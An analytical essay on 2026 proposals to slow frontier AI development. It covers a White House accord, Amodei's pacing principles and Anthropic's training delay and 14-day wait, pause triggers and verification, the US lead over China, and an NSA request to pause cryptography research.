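On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws.

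Basu summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord includes something like the evaluators in Amodei's plan, but not the plan's limits on the rate of progress.

On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors a month before the deadline for settling what the auditors will check. Auditors could help verify a slowdown if companies or governments agreed on one.

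### AI 2040 and the call for a pause

The AI Futures Project went further in November, calling for a pause or at least substantial pacing when it moved its forecasts forward. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the group expects, a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would come years too late.

The group's plan for a slower path, *AI 2040 Plan A*, includes complete openness about AI research and wide access to AI. Openness would help outsiders check that no developer was secretly speeding up during a slowdown, and would make it harder for a few people to gain control of the technology. But it would also help slower developers catch up. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment, saying that publication could accelerate its rivals. The plan's openness is therefore safest if every capable developer is already bound by the same limits,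 rather than still racing.

### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law. Parekh explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
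- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators:** the law would require what Anthropic had volunteered in September.
- **A speed limit:** companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** beyond certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model unless safety and security had kept up.

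These principles go well beyond the June proposal because they cover what a company does with a model before anyone outside can use it. They also address part of Karpf's criticism by giving evaluators legal backing, although a company would still have written the first draft of its own regulation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, but thinks Amodei has asserted but not shown that careful work can make AI's risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic will encourage its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that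 even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate.

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others were moving.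 Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

### What stops

People who support a "pause" may have very different things in mind, as Barak's distinction between training, research and sales shows. In 2026, companies, officials and campaigners discussed stopping at least six activities:

| What stops | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Anthropic's delay until January | Improving existing models |
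| Using a new model for capability research | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The same research with older models, and safety work with the new one |
| Using a new model throughout the company | Anthropic's delay to the full internal deployment of one model | Limited internal use |
| Releasing new models to the public | Anthropic's pause in general releases | All internal use |
| Research in one field | The US request to pause work on cryptography | Research in every other field |
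| Developing superintelligence | The ban that Hinton, Bengio and others proposed in 2025 | Work on less powerful AI |

A pause in releases delays criminals' access to a model, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one. The pause may also leave the public and lawmakers with an out-of-date picture of what AI can do.

The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, but it would make little difference at the present pace. If researchers work 80 percent as fast with the old model as with the new one, they would lose about three days of progress per model by waiting 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, in which case they would lose 12 to 18 days on the same assumption.

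The wait would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, where each redesign takes less time than the last. If every model has to wait 14 days before working on its successor, no more than 26 generations can follow one another in a year. A 90-day wait would lower the limit to four. Such a rule could prevent a runaway loop while hardly slowing ordinary research. A company could weaken the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count as advancing the frontier.

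### What starts and ends a slowdown

The simplest slowdown lasts for a fixed time, like the six months proposed in the 2023 letter. Everyone can see when it ends, but it may end before the safety work does. A slowdown that lasts until developers meet a condition avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge whether they have met it. Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safety and security are good enough to begin training in January. The proposed ban on superintelligence would end only after broad scientific agreement and strong public support, which might never come.

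*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which failed tests for dangerous capabilities trigger the pause. It describes four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- They all hire the same auditor and pause if any developer's model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

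Competition law is a serious obstacle to any agreement among companies to slow down, because a promise by rivals to hold back better products can look like a cartel. This is one reason Amodei's second step needs governments. A company also takes less legal risk by slowing down alone than by agreeing to do so with competitors, although it loses more by acting alone.

A trigger based on tests is only as reliable as those tests, and by August Anthropic's most concrete ones could no longer distinguish its better models. According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The metric is continuous, but a model could improve on it without getting better at hacking or biology.

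Detailed rules can also distract from the dangers that matter. Amodei wrote in June that when Anthropic set fixed safety requirements for future models, ones that turned out to be nearly irrelevant could take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while the list left out some of the largest risks. A company can revise its own policy within months, but Congress would find it much harder to revise a law.

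### How to verify it

Some parts of a slowdown are easy to check. Customers would notice a new release, and an evaluator inside the company could hardly miss a large training run, which occupies many chips, often for months. Checking how staff use a model is harder. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capability research. An evaluator would need records of what the model did and a rule for classifying such projects.

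Evaluators must also be able to publish what they find, which METR could only partly do at Anthropic.

Checking another country's developers is even harder, and Amodei named no method for it. In his November essay, he welcomed a hotline that the White House had agreed with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to a runaway swarm, but neither could use it to confirm that the other had slowed down. Inspectors with enough access to confirm a slowdown might also learn commercial or military secrets, which gives both governments a reason to refuse them.

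### Followers catching up

Parekh reports that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year and a 12-month lead in two. If the US delayed a dangerous capability by longer than its lead, a Chinese developer would reach it first.

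Amodei wants an extra year or two, but a US lead over China of six to 12 months would provide a year at most. To get more time, China would have to slow down too, or the US would have to lengthen its lead. He proposes both, through international coordination and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. The two policies may conflict, since China has less reason to agree to a slowdown with a country that is trying to hold it back.

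The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that followers keep their speed when the leader slows down. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer. *America First* considers whether the US could slow down without an agreement, on the grounds that no other country can currently build a frontier model. The answer depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. A developer that publishes less during a slowdown would keep its lead for longer, but would also make the slowdown harder to verify.

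Competition within the US is closer. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could halve that lead. A law that applied to all American developers would remove this disadvantage, which may be why Amodei asks for one while adopting only 14 of the 60 to 90 days he recommends.

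### Cryptography as a test case

A government can also try to slow one dangerous field, which is closer to Barak's preference for narrow restrictions aimed at specific risks. In December 2026, the disputed field was cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses and had told the US government about them. *The New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

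The companies replied on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also opposed a slowdown, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wanted researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully, but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

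Her objection is strongest if the research also helps defenders. Suppose banks and phone makers need five years to replace a weak method, and a hostile state will discover the weakness on its own in three. If the replacement work starts now, people are exposed for two years. If a one-year pause delays only the replacement, they are exposed for three years, but if it delays only the hostile state's discovery, they are exposed for one.

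The effect of the NSA's request would therefore depend on whether the small team could warn the people who need to repair their systems, and on how soon outsiders would find the same weaknesses. The NSA also has mixed incentives, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Karpf's question about who should decide applies to a government agency too.

Cryptography should be one of the easier fields to slow. The request concerned only two companies, the subject is well defined, and a government agency already had the findings. Still, the request did not lead to an announced pause. A general slowdown would involve more companies and several governments, and it would be much less clear which work should stop.

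### Evidence that anyone has slowed

By early December 2026, the main evidence of an actual slowdown was Anthropic's account of its own decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's CEO, may extend the training delay if he is not satisfied by January. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay and that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails.

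The delay is more credible than a general statement of support because it has a date and a likely cost. But outsiders do not know how firm the November date was, just as they could not tell how much of the six months OpenAI spent working on GPT-4 before its release was a deliberate delay. Embedded evaluators could determine how firm the date was by checking Anthropic's earlier plans.

Anthropic had reasons besides safety to announce a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading in a volatile share is weak evidence, but there was no sign in it that investors expected the delay to do serious damage.

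No measurement yet shows slower progress. METR's assessment ended in October, before the training delay began, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's September essay. The staff transfers may eventually slow capability research more than the 14-day wait, since they include several of the company's most senior capability researchers. To detect any change, analysts will need scores from several later models, which will not be available until well after the six weeks end.
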